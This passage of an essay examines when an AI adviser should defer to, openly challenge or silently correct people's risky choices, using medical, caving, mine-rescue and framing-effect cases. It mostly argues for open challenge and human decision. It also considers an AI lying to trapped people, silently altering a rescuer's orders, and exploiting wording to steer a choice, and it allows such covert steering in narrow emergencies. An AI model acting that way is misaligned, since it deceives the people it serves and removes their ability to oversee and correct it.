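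A written instruction such as "nobody gets left behind" predicts less than past choices do, but it gives a reason, which Thoma says choices can't reveal. An adviser could use past choices to notice what someone tends to do and then ask why. Designers will also have to decide what an adviser should do when written instructions and past choices conflict. When Ellis and Huang gave models both, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of the conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

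### When the life is one's own

An adviser who disagrees with a choice could correct it silently, challenge it openly once, or defer. Silent correction includes changing the plan, adjusting the figures or leaving out an option. To challenge the choice openly, the adviser gives the figures, the best reason against the choice and any better alternative, then leaves the decision to the person. The best response depends on who might die and whether the person's preference is stable.

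The case for deferring is strongest when patients are choosing their own treatment. They will live with the result, and they probably know better than anyone whether the next year matters more to them than the tenth. Thoma's Cookie Monster is relevant here because people can reasonably be bolder or more cautious than average with what is theirs.

An adviser can still usefully challenge a choice, and should sometimes do so firmly. If a patient prefers a 25% chance of a cure to a 40% chance of the same cure, no attitude to risk explains the preference, because expected utility theory, prospect theory and Buchak's theory all rank the 40% chance higher. The patient has either misunderstood or cares about something the figures leave out, such as the side effects or the way they would die. The doctor should find out which before going along with the choice.

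Correcting a patient's answers without telling them makes sense only when the patient can't respond and nobody else can speak for them. Doing nothing is also a choice, so the doctor may have to rely on old survey answers. Even then, if the recommendation depends on how much the doctor adjusts those answers, as it does for the lung cancer patient who said two years, the doctor should tell the family that the answers don't settle what to recommend.

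### When companions share the risk

Suppose ten cavers are trapped together. They could draw lots for four places on a safe route, or all attempt a flooded passage, with a 25% chance that everyone survives and a 75% chance that everyone dies. All ten understand the odds and want to go together. The attempt saves 1.5 fewer people on average, but the people at risk have accepted that, and the value of sharing one fate is theirs to judge. If an adviser on the surface lied to them that the passage was blocked, in order to save the extra 1.5, the survivors would have good reason to be furious.

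An adviser should be less sure that all ten really agree. Sunstein describes how people adopt the views of those around them or keep quiet to protect their reputation, and how discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans. A caver may not want to be the one who asks for a place on the safe route. It is therefore most useful to challenge each person separately, if possible before the group has talked, or to hold a secret vote if they can't speak in private.

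If nine people want the passage and one wants the lottery, the nine can't consent for the tenth. The adviser then has a reason to press for a plan that keeps the tenth person's fair chance of a safe place, even if the others think it disloyal.

### When strangers depend on the decision

The argument for silent correction is strongest in the mine case. Replacing the rescuer's order with the sure-rescue order would save 15 more people on average. The usual objection to paternalism doesn't apply, because the correction protects the miners, not the rescuer.

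But the adviser's figures could be wrong. The sure rescue is better on average only if it saves more than 25 people, and a rescuer at the site may have seen that the upper tunnel is starting to give way. The rescuer can say so if the adviser openly challenges the choice, but if the adviser silently corrects it, the mistake goes into the order. If many rescue services used the same software, they would all repeat the mistake.

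Secrecy also makes it unclear who is responsible. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that people who supervise an AI system share responsibility for what it does. A rescuer can't supervise a change they don't know about, but would probably have to explain it to 60 families. Once rescuers learned that the software sometimes altered their orders, they would also have reason to doubt even its correct figures.

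Deferring to the rescuer is harder to justify than deferring to a patient, because the rescuer's authority to choose a plan is held for the miners' benefit. At the break-even chance of 40%, this makes little difference, and an adviser can reasonably accept either plan. As the odds get worse, the rescuer needs a better reason, one that the miners could accept. "They would have wanted to stay together" might be such a reason if the rescuer knows them. "I couldn't live with leaving anyone behind" is not, because it is about the rescuer's feelings.

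The adviser should therefore challenge the order openly and present the alternatives, including a lottery for the 40 places. If the rescuer still wants the attempt after hearing this, repeating the point wastes time the miners need. A new fact or option would justify speaking again. The adviser can also say that it disagrees and ask for the rescuer's superior to review the order.

If nobody is available to review the attempt and it will go ahead anyway, the adviser has a strong reason to help. Each percentage point that good planning adds to the chance of success saves one more miner on average. Refusing would make sense if it might stop the attempt, but if it only makes the attempt clumsier, it leaves the miners worse off.

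### When the choice changes with the wording

Some people would choose the gamble after reading how many will die, and the sure rescue after reading how many will live. If an adviser defers to them, whoever wrote the briefing effectively makes the choice.

The inconsistency doesn't show which answer is wrong. Infante and colleagues describe one approach, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, of respecting only the choices that stay the same under every description and accepting that the rest are unclear.

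In the disease problem, someone who follows the formulas from the money experiments has no settled preference for an adviser to respect whenever the chance of saving everyone is between 17% and 42%.

When a person's choice depends on how the options are worded, an adviser could exploit this by using whichever wording leads to the better plan. This corrects the person without telling them, and it works only because their choice is unreliable. It might be excusable if strangers' lives depend on the choice and there is time for just one sentence over a bad radio link. Normally the adviser can give both the number of people who would be saved and the number who would die, point out that the person's answer changes with the wording, and ask which reason they would be willing to defend to the people at risk.

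Some people will settle on an answer, but others may stay torn, like the people Kahneman and Tversky described. A patient who is torn can often take a few days to decide, while someone responsible for 600 strangers may have to decide now. If the gamble has a 33% chance of success, an adviser can let them choose either option. At 31%, the gamble saves 14 fewer people on average than the sure rescue, and a preference that disappears when someone changes a verb isn't a good enough reason to accept that. The adviser should recommend the sure rescue and explain why.
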